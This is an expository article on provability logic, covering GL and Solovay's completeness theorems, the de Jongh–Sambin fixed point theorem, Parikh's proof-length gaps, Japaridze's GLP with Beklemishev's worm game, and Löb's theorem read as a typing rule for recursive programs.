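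To apply GL to arithmetic, we replace each variable with a sentence of PA and read □ as PA's provability formula. If GL proves a formula, then PA proves every sentence we get from it this way. This is the arithmetical soundness of GL, and it holds because the second axiom is D2, necessitation is D1, and PA proves Löb's axiom.

Soundness leaves open whether PA proves some further general law about provability that GL lacks. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that it does not:

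GL ⊢ A if and only if PA proves every arithmetical sentence that results from A.

By Solovay's theorem, if GL does not prove a formula, we can replace its variables with particular sentences of arithmetic so that PA does not prove the result either. For example, GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, "p is either provable or refutable", so there is a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes.

### A chain of worlds

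To show that a formula is unprovable in a modal logic, logicians usually look for a model in which it fails. A model consists of worlds, a relation that specifies which worlds each world "sees", and a truth value for each variable at each world. The connectives work as usual within a world, and □P holds at a world if P holds at every world that world sees.

The most useful model for GL is a chain of worlds 0, 1, 2, and so on, where □P holds at a world if P holds at every lower world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every formula □P holds there, including □⊥. At every other world □⊥ fails, because ⊥ holds nowhere. □□⊥ holds at worlds 0 and 1, and in general □ⁿ⊥, which is ⊥ with n boxes in front, holds exactly at the worlds below n. World 0 therefore represents a situation in which PA is inconsistent. PA is in fact consistent, but by the second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove this.

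Löb's axiom holds at every world of the chain. Suppose □P fails at world n. Then P fails at some world below n. Let m be the lowest such world. Since P holds everywhere below m, □P holds at m while P does not. Hence □P → P fails at m, and □(□P → P) fails at n. On the chain, Löb's axiom amounts to the fact that every non-empty set of natural numbers has a least member.

The same argument works for any model in which the relation is transitive and no path of worlds, each seeing the next, goes on forever. In 1971 Krister Segerberg proved a strong converse, that GL proves every formula that holds at every world of every finite model of this kind. De Jongh and Kripke proved it independently.

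Formulas with variables sometimes need models that branch. The formula

□((p ∧ □p) → q) ∨ □((q ∧ □q) → p)

holds everywhere on the chain, whichever worlds we choose to make p and q true. But it fails at a world that sees only two dead ends, one where p is true and q false, and one where q is true and p false. So GL does not prove it.

The chain is enough for formulas without variables. In a finite branching model, the rank of a world is the length of the longest path that starts there. A world of rank n sees worlds of every lower rank and no others, so a formula without variables has the same truth value there as at world n of the chain.

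A formula without variables is therefore provable in PA exactly when it holds at every world of the chain. If it holds at every world, then it is provable by Segerberg's theorem and soundness. Conversely, suppose that A fails at world n. The formula □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ⁿ⊥ holds only at world n, so it implies ¬A at every world, and PA proves this implication. If PA also proved A, it would prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥, which is reflection for □ⁿ⊥. By Löb's theorem it would then prove □ⁿ⊥, which is false if PA is sound.

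Truth requires less than provability. A formula without variables is true if it holds from some world upward, and false if it fails from some world upward. This is because □D is true exactly when PA proves D, which happens exactly when D holds at every world. If D fails at some world, □D is false at every higher world. At a sufficiently high world, then, every boxed part of a formula has its actual truth value. Consistency, ¬□⊥, fails at world 0 and holds from world 1 upward, so it is true but not provable.

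Solovay's second theorem identifies the modal formulas whose arithmetical readings are all true. They are exactly the theorems of the logic S, which adds reflection, □A → A for every A, to the theorems of GL and keeps modus ponens but not necessitation. S drops necessitation because reflection is true but PA cannot always prove it. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) includes a reduction of this question about truth to a question about GL: S proves A exactly when GL proves that A follows from the formulas □B → B for every □B that occurs in A.

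### The tower PA+n

The worlds of the chain correspond to a sequence of theories. Let PA+0 be PA, and let each next theory add the axiom that the one before is consistent. PA+1 adds ¬□⊥. PA+2 adds that PA+1 is consistent, and since PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥, the new axiom is equivalent to ¬□□⊥. Continuing in this way, we find that PA+n is equivalent to PA with the single extra axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, which holds at world n and at all higher worlds. So for a formula A without variables:

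PA+n proves A if and only if A holds at world n and at every world above it.

In world n, PA+n is inconsistent but all the earlier theories are consistent. The height at which a formula becomes permanently true is the number of consistency axioms needed to prove it. Every true formula without variables has such a height, so some theory in the tower proves it. Some true sentences of arithmetic are not provable in any of these theories, because the union of the theories still has a Gödel sentence.

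Saitou and Noguchi, following Visser, define the height of a theory as the least n for which the theory proves □ⁿ⊥. Here □ now stands for provability in that theory. PA has infinite height, since it proves none of these sentences. The consistent but unsound theory PA + □⊥ has height 1, because it proves its own inconsistency. For a theory of finite height n, the laws of provability are those of GL together with □ⁿ⊥, which leaves only the worlds below n. Solovay's theorem in its original form therefore needs an assumption about the theory, and 1-consistency is enough.

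### Solovay's walk through a model

The hard half of Solovay's theorem starts with a formula A that GL doesn't prove and has to find arithmetical sentences for which PA doesn't prove it either. Segerberg's theorem supplies a finite tree of worlds with A false at its root, r. Solovay added a starting point s that sees every world of the tree, and defined a function h that moves through this model while it goes through the proofs of PA in order:

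- Start at s.
- If the current proof shows that h does not come to rest at w, and the present position sees w, move to w.
- Otherwise stay.

The function h eventually comes to rest at some world, because there are finitely many worlds and h never returns to one it has left. The definition of h refers to the world where h itself comes to rest, so it needs the diagonal lemma. Let L_w be the sentence "h comes to rest at w". PA proves three facts about these sentences.

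First, h comes to rest in exactly one place.

Second, if h rests at w, then PA does not prove ¬L_v for any world v that w sees. Every theorem has infinitely many proofs, so if PA proved ¬L_v, h would meet a proof of it after arriving at w and move to v.

Third, if h rests at a world w other than s, then PA proves that h rests at some world that w sees. PA can verify by calculation that h reaches w. Since h moves to w only if PA proves ¬L_w, PA also proves that h does not rest at w and so must move on to a world that w sees.

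Together, these facts make provability behave like the box in the model. We read each variable p as "h comes to rest at a world where p is true". Induction on the structure of a formula then shows that PA proves the following: if h comes to rest at a world w of the tree, the formula's arithmetical reading is true exactly when the formula is true at w. In particular, PA proves that if L_r, then the arithmetical reading of A is false. So if PA proved this reading of A, it would also prove ¬L_r.

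But h never leaves s. It moves to a world only on finding a proof that it will not rest there, so if it ever left s, PA would have proved a false sentence about the world where it finally stopped. Since h rests at s, and s sees r, the second fact implies that PA does not prove ¬L_r. PA therefore does not prove this reading of A.

A single reading of the variables can even work for all the unprovable formulas at once, and *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) uses this version. For a long time, the only known way to prove the theorem used the self-referential function. *Solovay's completeness without fixed points* (2017) gives a proof that avoids it and reports finding no earlier one.

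Proof assistants have now checked much of this. *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022) covers the completeness of GL for finite models. Saitou and Noguchi used Lean to check Gödel's two incompleteness theorems and both of Solovay's theorems. They know of no earlier machine-checked proof of Solovay's theorem. Their development does not yet fully prove the version with a single reading for all formulas.

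The theorem holds for PA and for any other 1-consistent theory that has a suitable list of axioms, can carry out a modest amount of induction, and can prove that 2ˣ exists for every x. Whether it holds for certain weaker theories is still open, and the answer may depend on unsolved problems in computational complexity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this generality is also a limitation, because GL cannot express the differences between the theories it applies to.

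### Why each equation has one solution

Gödel's sentence solves the equation p ↔ ¬□p, and Henkin's solves p ↔ □p. In both, the right-hand side is modalized in p, meaning that p occurs there only inside a box. The diagonal lemma guarantees an arithmetical solution to every such equation, because a box turns p into a claim about p's code number. An occurrence of p outside every box would require a formula for truth, which PA doesn't have.

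Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the fixed point theorem in the mid-1970s. If A(p) is modalized in p, there is a formula B that does not contain p, and contains no variables that A(p) lacks, such that

GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B).

*Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) dates de Jongh's unpublished proofs to 1974. According to Kurahashi and Okawa's *Effectively constructible fixed points in Sacchetti's modal logics of provability* (2018), Sambin's proof works purely by manipulating formulas and gives a procedure for computing B.

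The fixed point is also unique, in that GL ⊢ B ↔ C for any other solution C. *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* (2017) credits this discovery to Claudio Bernardi as well as to Sambin and de Jongh. *A primer on provability logic* stresses that uniqueness extends to solutions expressible only in the language of arithmetic.

Löb's theorem gives a short proof of this. Suppose that PA proves both D ↔ A(D) and E ↔ A(E), where D and E are any sentences of arithmetic. If D and E are provably equivalent, we can replace one with the other inside a box, and these are the only places where A(p) has a p. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves

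□(D ↔ E) → (A(D) ↔ A(E)).

By the two original equivalences, PA also proves □(D ↔ E) → (D ↔ E). This is reflection for D ↔ E, so by Löb's theorem it proves D ↔ E.

The chain shows why there is exactly one solution. At world n, the truth value of A(p) depends only on the values of p at lower worlds, because a boxed formula's truth at n depends only on those worlds. We can therefore start at world 0, where every boxed formula is true, calculate p there, and work upward, getting exactly one value at each world.

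### Working out the fixed points

Gödel's equation is p ↔ ¬□p. At world 0, □p is true because there are no lower worlds, so p is false. At every higher world, □p is false because p is false at world 0, which is below it, so p is true. The formula ¬□⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA, is also false at world 0 and true everywhere else. Gödel's first unprovable sentence, G, is therefore provably equivalent to the consistency statement in his second theorem, even though only G seems to be about itself.

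The sentence "This sentence is refutable" corresponds to p ↔ □¬p. At world 0, everything boxed is true, so p is true. At every higher world, □¬p is false because ¬p fails at world 0, so p is false. The fixed point is therefore □⊥, which is also true only at world 0.

The sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem solves p ↔ (□p → q). Suppose that q is false at world 2 and true at worlds 0, 1 and 3. At worlds 0, 1 and 2, □p is true, so p has the same value as q. At world 3, □p is false because p is false at world 2, so p is true. The sentence □q → q has the same values as p at all four worlds. The argument works for any choice of values for q, because p is always first false at the same world as q.

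In the table, ⊤ stands for any tautology.

| Equation | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | Fixed point | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ | true; PA+1 proves it but PA does not |
| p ↔ □p | true | true | true | ⊤ | PA proves it |
| p ↔ □¬p | true | false | false | □⊥ | false; PA+1 refutes it but PA does not |
| p ↔ (□p → q) | same as q | same as q, or true if q fails at world 0 | same as q, or true if q fails at a lower world | □q → q | true; PA proves it only if it proves q |

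The last row shows that Löb's sentence ψ, which seems to be about itself, is equivalent to □P → P, reflection for P. Löb's theorem assumes that PA proves □P → P.

For equations with other variables, Sevilla Molina (2016), in *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, describes a method that doesn't use worlds. If all occurrences of p lie inside one outermost box, □D(p), replacing □D(p) with ⊤ gives a formula H, and substituting H for p in the original formula gives the solution. For ¬□p, H is ¬⊤, which simplifies to ⊥, so the solution is ¬□⊥. For □p → q, H simplifies to q, so the solution is □q → q.

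This works because □D(p) and □D(H) have the same value at every world. If □D(p) is true at a world, it is also true at every lower world, so p and H have the same value at all of them, and □D(H) is true as well. If □D(p) is false at a world, then D(p) fails at some visible world, and we can choose a lowest such world. □D(p) is true there and at every world below it, so p again agrees with H at these worlds. D(H) therefore fails at the chosen world too, and □D(H) is false at the original world.

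Sevilla Molina applies the method to p ↔ ¬□(q → p), where p means "PA does not prove that q implies this sentence". The first step gives ⊥ and the second gives ¬□(q → ⊥), which is ¬□¬q. This means that PA doesn't refute q, or equivalently that PA with q as an extra axiom is consistent. We should expect this result, because the original equation defines the Gödel sentence of that stronger theory. If several boxes contain p, repeating the procedure eliminates them one at a time.

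The theorem also covers several sentences that refer to one another, as long as every reference is inside a box. Let p say that q is provable, and let q say that p is not provable:

p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p.

At world 0, p is true and q is false. At world 1, p is false because q was false at world 0, and q is false because p was true there. From world 2 upward, p is false and q is true. So p is □⊥ and q is ¬□□⊥. The sentence q is true, and PA+2 proves it but PA+1 does not. This would be hard to guess from the two English sentences. Researchers later used similar systems of equations to calculate what programs do when each searches for proofs about the other.

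### Self-reference eliminated, and its price

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that self-reference "is not really necessary" here. Any sentence the diagonal lemma produces from a modalized formula is equivalent to one we can write down without the lemma. With □ fixed, we can also speak of *the* Gödel sentence of PA, since all solutions of its equation are provably equivalent.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses self-reference, and GL takes the theorem as an axiom. *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* shows algebraically that Löb's axiom and fixed points are interchangeable. If an algebra satisfies the other modal laws, including □A → □□A, then it satisfies Löb's axiom exactly when all its modalized equations have solutions.

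Another advantage of GL is that, unlike PA, it is decidable. An algorithm can determine whether GL proves a given formula by searching for a counterexample among finite trees, up to a depth that depends on the formula. If there is no counterexample, GL proves the formula.

The calculation is easy when p is the only variable in the equation. As we go up the chain, each boxed formula can change from true to false once and never back. If no boxed formula changes at one step, nothing changes at any later step. In an equation with k boxes, the truth values therefore stop changing by world k, so a table of worlds 0 to k is enough.

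With arbitrary variables, the problem is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the formula, but it is as hard as any problem solvable within such a limit. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case. *A primer on provability logic* suggests that this may not matter much in practice, because the formulas of interest tend to be short.

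### Where the calculation stops

The fixed point theorem requires the formula to be modalized, meaning that p occurs only inside boxes. The truth-teller equation, p ↔ p, has every sentence as a solution, and the liar equation, p ↔ ¬p, has none. Adding a box elsewhere in the formula need not help. For example, p ↔ (p ∧ □p) describes the sentence "This sentence is both true and provable". At world 0, □p is true, so the equation reduces to p ↔ p, and both ⊤ and ⊥ are solutions. The negative equation, p ↔ ¬(p ∧ □p), reduces to p ↔ ¬p at world 0 and has no solution. Being modalized is sufficient for a fixed point but not necessary, and Sevilla Molina lists finding an exact condition as an open problem.

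The theorem also fails if we add quantifiers to GL in the obvious way. Franco Montagna found a modalized formula of this larger language with no fixed point, as *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics* (2019) recounts. Arithmetic still has a sentence that solves the equation, by the diagonal lemma, but no formula of the modal language expresses it. Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no quantified version of GL fully captures provability in PA, because no mechanically recognisable set of axioms generates exactly the valid principles.

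Rosser's provability formula fails in a different way. If PA is consistent, the formula is true of the same sentences as □, but it does not satisfy all the laws of GL. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) shows that no formula of Rosser's type satisfies both D2 and D3. The uniqueness proof above needs D2 to replace equivalent sentences inside a box, then uses Löb's theorem, which needs both conditions.

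According to *Extensional Independence* (2025), David Guaspari and Solovay proved in 1979 that PA can prove all Rosser sentences equivalent under some constructions of Rosser's formula but not under others. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) shows that if the theory is consistent, all its Rosser sentences of the usual form are true, so they have the same truth value even when the theory cannot prove them equivalent.

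Henkin's question has no single answer for Rosser's formula. PA proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense, so 0 = 1 is provably equivalent to its own provability in that sense. So is 0 = 0, as it was with □. The equation therefore always has a solution that PA proves and another that it refutes. Whether it also has solutions that PA neither proves nor refutes depends on how Rosser's formula is constructed.

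## Results on proof length, independence and recursive programs, from 1971

Gödel and Löb used self-reference to answer questions about incompleteness and about self-reference itself. Parikh's *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971) applied it to a more ordinary question, whether it can be much easier to prove that a sentence has a proof than to prove the sentence. Lev Beklemishev later used a richer provability logic to find a simple game with lists of numbers that always ends, although PA cannot prove that it does. A rule of the same form as Löb's lets programmers write recursive definitions that never get stuck.

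### A short proof that a long proof exists

Let N be a huge number with a short description, such as 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence C for which PA proves

C ↔ "C has no PA proof with fewer than N symbols".

If PA is consistent, C is true. Suppose C had a proof with fewer than N symbols. Then PA would prove C, but it would also prove by calculation that this short proof exists, and so it would prove ¬C.

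C is also provable. There are only finitely many strings of fewer than N symbols, so a proof in PA can check each one and show that none is a proof of C. *proving peano arithmetic partially consistent* (2017) notes that the length of such a proof is exponential in N. There might be a shorter proof, but since C is true, every proof of it has at least N symbols, which is too many for anyone to write down.

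Yet PA has a short proof of □C. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* gives it in four lines:

1. If C has no proof, then it has no proof with fewer than N symbols, so C is true.
2. If C is true, then checking all the shorter strings proves it, so C has a proof.
3. By lines 1 and 2, if C has no proof, then C has a proof.
4. So C has a proof.

Line 1 is the self-referential step, because it uses the equivalence between C and a claim about C's own proofs. Line 2 uses the principle P → □P, which fails in general but holds for C because a finite check settles whether C is true. PA can prove in general that every successful check of this kind yields a proof, so the argument doesn't have to include the check for N. The argument also has to refer to N by its short description, because the numeral for N is longer than N symbols.

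PA proves □C → C, the instance of reflection for C, because it proves C. Every proof of □C → C is also enormously long, since a short one, combined with the short proof of □C, would give a short proof of C.

### Gaps of any size, by Löb's theorem

Parikh's theorem is more general. Carbone (1991), in *Provable Fixed Points in IΔ0 + Ω1*, states it for any primitive recursive function g, including exponentials, towers of exponentials and functions that grow much faster. For each such g, PA proves a sentence s whose smallest proof code is larger than g(z), where z is the smallest code of a proof of □s.

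Carbone credits Dick de Jongh and Franco Montagna with a simpler proof than Parikh's, and its main idea is a direct application of Löb's theorem. Let s be equivalent to "some number z encodes a proof of □s, and no number up to g(z) encodes a proof of s". Inside PA, suppose □□s. Then □s has a proof. Let z be the smallest number that encodes one. If no number up to g(z) encodes a proof of s, then s is true, and a finite calculation with z confirms it, so □s holds. If some number up to g(z) does, then □s holds because s has a proof. PA therefore proves □□s → □s.

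This is reflection for □s, so by Löb's theorem PA proves □s. Since PA is sound, □s is true, which means that PA also proves s. Therefore s is true, and this is the gap we wanted.

According to *Polynomially and superexponentially shorter proofs in fragments of arithmetic* (1992), the property that s ascribes to itself has only provable fixed points. The same is true of the property that Henkin's sentence ascribes to itself. Carbone extended the result to a theory too weak to prove that 2ˣ exists for every x. The step from s to □s is probably not always available in that theory, because if it were, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory would be false, so she replaced the step with a weaker principle.

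The gap is a reason to add Parikh's rule, which allows the step from □P to P, to PA. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) notes that the rule gives no new theorems but makes some proofs much shorter. With it, C follows from □C in one line. *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle* (2018) explains that provability with this rule is therefore known as "fast provability".

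PA cannot prove that the rule is harmless. If it could, it would prove □□⊥ → □⊥, because the rule turns a proof of □⊥ into a proof of ⊥. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove □⊥, its own inconsistency.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936

Parikh compared two sentences in one theory, whereas Gödel, in a two-page note of 1936, had compared the proofs of one sentence in two theories. Gödel considered arithmetic about numbers only, then arithmetic that also deals with sets of numbers, then with sets of those sets, and so on. He claimed that each step up shortens the proofs of some sentences that the lower system already proves, and that there is no bound on how much shorter they become.

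The sentence C is an example of the effect with a smaller step. The argument that C is true relies only on the consistency of PA, and it can be carried out in PA. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so C has a short proof in PA+1, while any proof of C in PA has at least N symbols.

Buss points out in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* that Gödel gave no proof of his claim. Parikh proved the first case in 1973, for a version of PA that expresses addition and multiplication by relations instead of functions, and later extended the result to every level. Buss then proved the claim for PA in its usual form.

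Gödel measured length in lines, which was one difficulty. Only finitely many proofs have fewer than N symbols, but infinitely many have two lines, because a line can be any length. Line counts also depend on the choice of axioms. Buss describes an artificial list of axioms for PA that gives every theorem a proof with the same number of lines. Parikh excluded such lists by requiring the axioms and rules to come from finitely many patterns.

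Parikh showed that, for his version of PA, if there is a fixed k such that PA proves each of A(0), A(1), A(2), ... in at most k lines, then PA proves "A(x) for every x". Let A(n) be "no PA proof of 0 = 1 has n lines or fewer". Arithmetic with sets proves that PA is consistent, so it proves every A(n) within some fixed number of lines. PA can't do this, because by Parikh's result it would then prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. The argument uses self-reference only through that theorem.

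### Long proofs without self-referential sentences

Short theorems can have very long proofs even when they are not self-referential. Peccatte (1998), in *Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov*, quotes a note in which Joel Spencer calls the existence of such theorems a folk theorem "surely known in the 1930's". No computable function of a theorem's length bounds the length of its shortest proof in PA, because we could then decide whether PA proves any given sentence by searching all proofs up to the bound, and no algorithm can decide this. However, the usual proof that no such algorithm exists does use a program applied to its own code.

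Harvey Friedman found natural examples about trees. One is that, for some number n, every list of n trees whose k-th tree has at most k + 10 vertices contains a tree that embeds in a later one. PA proves this, but every proof in PA is longer than a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) cites a similar result for a fast-growing function F. A certain fragment of PA proves, for each n, that the computation of F(n) ends, but only by an extremely long proof.

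In a 1971 paper, Parikh added to PA a predicate for "feasible" numbers, with axioms stating that 0 is feasible, that the successor of a feasible number is feasible, and that some enormous number θ is not. He did not allow the predicate in induction axioms. This theory is inconsistent, since applying the successor axiom repeatedly, starting from 0, proves that θ is feasible. But Parikh proved that any arithmetical sentence with a sufficiently short proof in this theory is already a theorem of PA, so any proof of a contradiction must be very long.

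Parikh's gap in proof length between P and □P also occurs for a sentence that does not refer to itself. Let K be "PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than N symbols". PA has a short proof of □K, because if K is true, a finite check proves it, and if K is false, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. The shortest proof of K grows with N, though the known argument for this refines Gödel's and still uses self-reference.

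### GLP: a box for each of a sequence of stronger theories

Beklemishev's game comes from GLP, a logic with levels of provability that Giorgi Japaridze introduced in his 1986 thesis. GLP has a box [n] for every natural number n, and [0] is the ordinary □. [1]P means P follows from PA and the true sentences of the form "every number has such and such a checkable property". For [2]P, the proof may also use true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that…", and each later box allows one more alternation of "every" and "there is".

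The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different reading of [1], in which the extra axioms are the generalisations whose instances PA proves one by one. Both readings satisfy the same laws. No algorithm can recognise all the extra axioms, so nobody could search for proofs in these theories.

The dual ⟨n⟩P abbreviates ¬[n]¬P and means that P is consistent with the theory at level n. So ⟨0⟩⊤ states that PA is consistent, and ⟨1⟩⊤ that it is 1-consistent. Every box obeys the laws of GL, and two further laws connect the levels:

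- [m]A → [n]A, if m ≤ n. A stronger theory proves everything that a weaker one does.
- ⟨m⟩A → [n]⟨m⟩A, if m < n. If A is consistent at one level, every higher level proves this.

By the second law, if a sentence is unprovable at one level, that fact is provable at a higher level. No such law holds for □ alone, because a consistent PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable. The statement ⟨0⟩A has the form "no number encodes a refutation of A", so if it is true, it is an axiom at level 1.

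These laws show that 1-consistency implies much more than consistency. If ⟨1⟩⊤ holds, the first law gives ⟨0⟩⊤, and the second then gives [1]⟨0⟩⊤. Since the theory at level 1 is consistent and proves ⟨0⟩⊤, we get ⟨1⟩⟨0⟩⊤, and hence ⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⊤. Repeating the argument gives ⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⟨0⟩⊤ and so on. These formulas are the extra axioms of PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and the rest of the tower, so ⟨1⟩⊤ implies them all.

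Unlike GL, GLP has no adequate models made of worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even its two-box version is not the logic of any class of such models. Logicians instead use topological spaces or calculate directly with the operations ⟨n⟩. To calculate this way, they treat provably equivalent sentences as one object. "And", "or", "not" and each ⟨n⟩ then become operations on these objects, and the resulting structure is called a provability algebra.

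### Measuring PA with worms

A worm is a formula, such as ⟨1⟩⟨0⟩⟨2⟩⊤, that we get by applying a finite sequence of these operations to ⊤. *The polytopologies of transfinite provability logic* (2012) defines an order on worms: v is below w if GLP proves w → ⟨0⟩v, meaning that w implies the consistency of v. No sequence of worms goes down forever in this order, so we can measure the height of each worm by an ordinal.

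Ordinals continue the natural numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on is ε₀. Like the natural numbers, the ordinals have no infinite descending sequence. A worm consisting of n zeros has height n. The worm ⟨1⟩⊤ is above all of these and has height ω, ⟨2⟩⊤ has height ω^ω, and the heights of all worms together are exactly the ordinals below ε₀.

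To measure the strength of PA itself, Beklemishev interpreted the boxes over elementary arithmetic. This much weaker theory proves that 2ˣ exists for every x and allows induction only for simple checkable properties. With this interpretation, adding the axioms ⟨0⟩⊤, ⟨1⟩⊤, ⟨2⟩⊤ and so on to elementary arithmetic gives a theory with the same theorems as PA.

A contradiction in PA would use only finitely many of these axioms, and the highest one implies the others, so some single worm would be inconsistent with elementary arithmetic. Beklemishev showed by elementary means that a worm is consistent if all the worms below it are. Induction along the order then shows that every worm is consistent, and therefore that PA is consistent. *Worms and Spiders* (2016) calls this a surprising application of the order. Gentzen's consistency proof also used induction up to ε₀, and Beklemishev's approach explains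 this ordinal in terms of consistency statements.

### The Worm game

In *The Worm principle*, Beklemishev turned this order into a game. We write a worm as a list of numbers in which the last number, the head, is the outermost operation. The steps are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. At step m:

- If the head is 0, delete it.
- If the head is greater than 0, find the last earlier number that is smaller than the head. Keep the list up to and including that number. Take the segment after it, lower the head by one, and write m + 1 copies of the resulting segment. If no earlier number is smaller than the head, the segment is the whole worm.

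The worm dies when the list is empty. The worm 1 1 lasts for 19 steps:

| Step | What happens | Worm after the step | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 1 | ω² |
| 1 | No number is smaller than the head, so two copies of "1 0" replace the worm | 1 0 1 0 | ω·2 + 1 |
| 2 | The head is 0 and disappears | 1 0 1 | ω·2 |
| 3 | "1 0" stays, and four copies of "0" follow it | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | ω + 5 |
| 4 to 8 | Five zeros disappear | 1 | ω |
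| 9 | Ten copies of "0" replace the worm | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 10 |
| 10 to 19 | Ten zeros disappear | empty | 0 |

A worm may get longer at some steps, but its height, which is an ordinal, falls at every step because GLP proves that each worm implies the consistency of its successor. Ordinals can't fall forever, so every worm dies. The worm 2 lasts for 51 steps, and the worm 3 lasts for far too many steps to write with ordinary exponents.

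PA can prove that any particular worm dies, but not that every worm dies. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) explains that this is because "every worm dies" is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA.

If PA is 1-consistent, then every worm dies. PA can prove that for every worm w, the sentence "w dies" is provable in PA. If some worm lived forever, PA would therefore prove a false sentence of the form "there is a step at which the list is empty", and so would not be 1-consistent. Conversely, suppose that every worm dies and that PA proves a number with some checkable property exists. Roughly speaking, the lifetime of a suitable worm gives a bound below which there is such a number. Since that worm dies, the bound exists, so the sentence PA proved is true.

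This second argument can be formalized in PA. So if PA proved that every worm dies, it would also prove its own 1-consistency, and hence its consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The rules of the game don't involve proofs, and the argument uses self-reference only in the proof of Gödel's theorem.

There is also a proof without that step, which compares rates of growth to show that worm lifetimes eventually exceed every computable function that PA can prove to be defined everywhere. Natural independent statements were known before the worm game. Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington used nonstandard models to find one about colourings of finite sets in the late 1970s, and Paris and Laurence Kirby followed with a game in which Hercules fights a hydra that grows new heads. Beklemishev contributed a method that gives simple independence proofs for both the worm and the hydra,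 and that leads from the logic to the worm game.

The method also works for theories other than PA. *Arithmetical and Hyperarithmetical Worm Battles* (Fernández-Duque, Joosten and colleagues, 2021) gives restricted versions of the game for fragments of PA. It also uses a version of GLP with infinite ordinals as levels to find independent principles for a stronger theory that includes sets of numbers. An earlier paper, *Independent Combinatoric Worm Principles for First Order Arithmetic and Beyond* (Papafilippou, 2020), studied the original principle and tried to generalise it in similar ways.

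### Recursive definitions that always produce output

A recursive program refers to itself in its own definition. Consider three definitions of an infinite stream of numbers, where "0 :: s" is the stream that starts with 0 and continues with s:

```
zeros = 0 :: zeros
nats  = 0 :: (add 1 to every element of nats)
stuck = everything after the first element of stuck
```

The first produces 0, 0, 0 and so on. The second produces 0, 1, 2 and so on, because each element is one more than the one before. The third never produces anything, because finding its first element requires its second, which requires its third, and so on.

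In 2000, Hiroshi Nakano introduced a modality for types that separates good definitions from bad ones. Its usual name is "later", written ▶. A value of type ▶A is a value of type A that becomes available one step later. A stream then consists of a number now and a stream later. Type theorists treat types as propositions and programs as their proofs, and nLab's *Löb's theorem* gives the rule for ▶ in this form:

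(▶P → P) → P.

As a rule for programs, Löb's theorem takes a function that makes a P now from a P that arrives one step later, and it produces a P. For nats, the function receives a stream s that arrives later and returns 0 followed by s with 1 added to every element. The rule applies because the function can output 0 before s arrives. For stuck, the function would have to return part of s immediately. But s has type ▶Stream and the result must have type Stream, so a type checker rejects the definition. There is no general way to get from ▶A to A, just as PA has no general way to get from □P to P.

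A value that we have now is still available later, so A → ▶A holds, but P → □P is not a law of provability. Löb's axiom, □(□P → P) → □P, also has boxes around its premise and conclusion that the rule for ▶ lacks. Without those boxes, PA would prove □⊥, as in the puzzle about the deduction theorem. Putting ⊥ for P in the rule for ▶ gives ¬¬▶⊥, but ▶⊥ does not follow because the logic of ▶ is constructive, meaning that it does not allow the step from "not not A" to A.

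The chain of worlds from GL also explains ▶. Let world n represent what we can observe in n steps after the first. ▶P holds at world 0, and it holds at world n + 1 if P holds at world n. We allow only propositions that stay true at every lower world. An implication holds at a world if, there and at every lower world, its conclusion is true whenever its premise is. Suppose ▶P → P holds at world n. Since ▶P holds at world 0, P does too. Then ▶P holds at world 1, so P also holds there, and so on up to n.

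The same calculation builds the stream nats one element at a time and shows that the stream is unique, for the same reason that a modalized equation has only one solution. Ordinary induction proves that the definition of nats works, even though it is self-referential.

### Löb's theorem as a program with its own source code

Löb's theorem itself can also be written as a program. Let □A now be the type of source code for programs of type A. A proof of □A → A is then a function f that takes the source code of such a program and returns a value of type A. From f, Löb's theorem constructs a program a that satisfies

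a = f(source code of a).

The program a obtains its own source code in the same way as the Python program that prints itself, but passes the complete code to f instead of printing it. For example, if f returns the length of any source code it receives, a outputs its own length. The source code of a must include that of f, which corresponds to the requirement that □P → P be provable in PA and not merely true.

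Gross's *lob*, a collection of computer-checkable definitions, formalises Löb's theorem in two ways. One uses axioms and follows *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*. The other uses a self-reproducing program with a precise type, and Gross describes it as only a start. He began it with Benja Fallenstein at a 2015 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation.

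The program version of Löb's theorem also rules out self-interpreters in some languages. A self-interpreter is a program that runs source code written in its own language, so it provides a function from □A to A for every type A. As nLab notes, a language has no self-interpreter if all its programs terminate and Löb's theorem holds for it. If it had one, the theorem would give a program of every type, including the empty type, which has no values.

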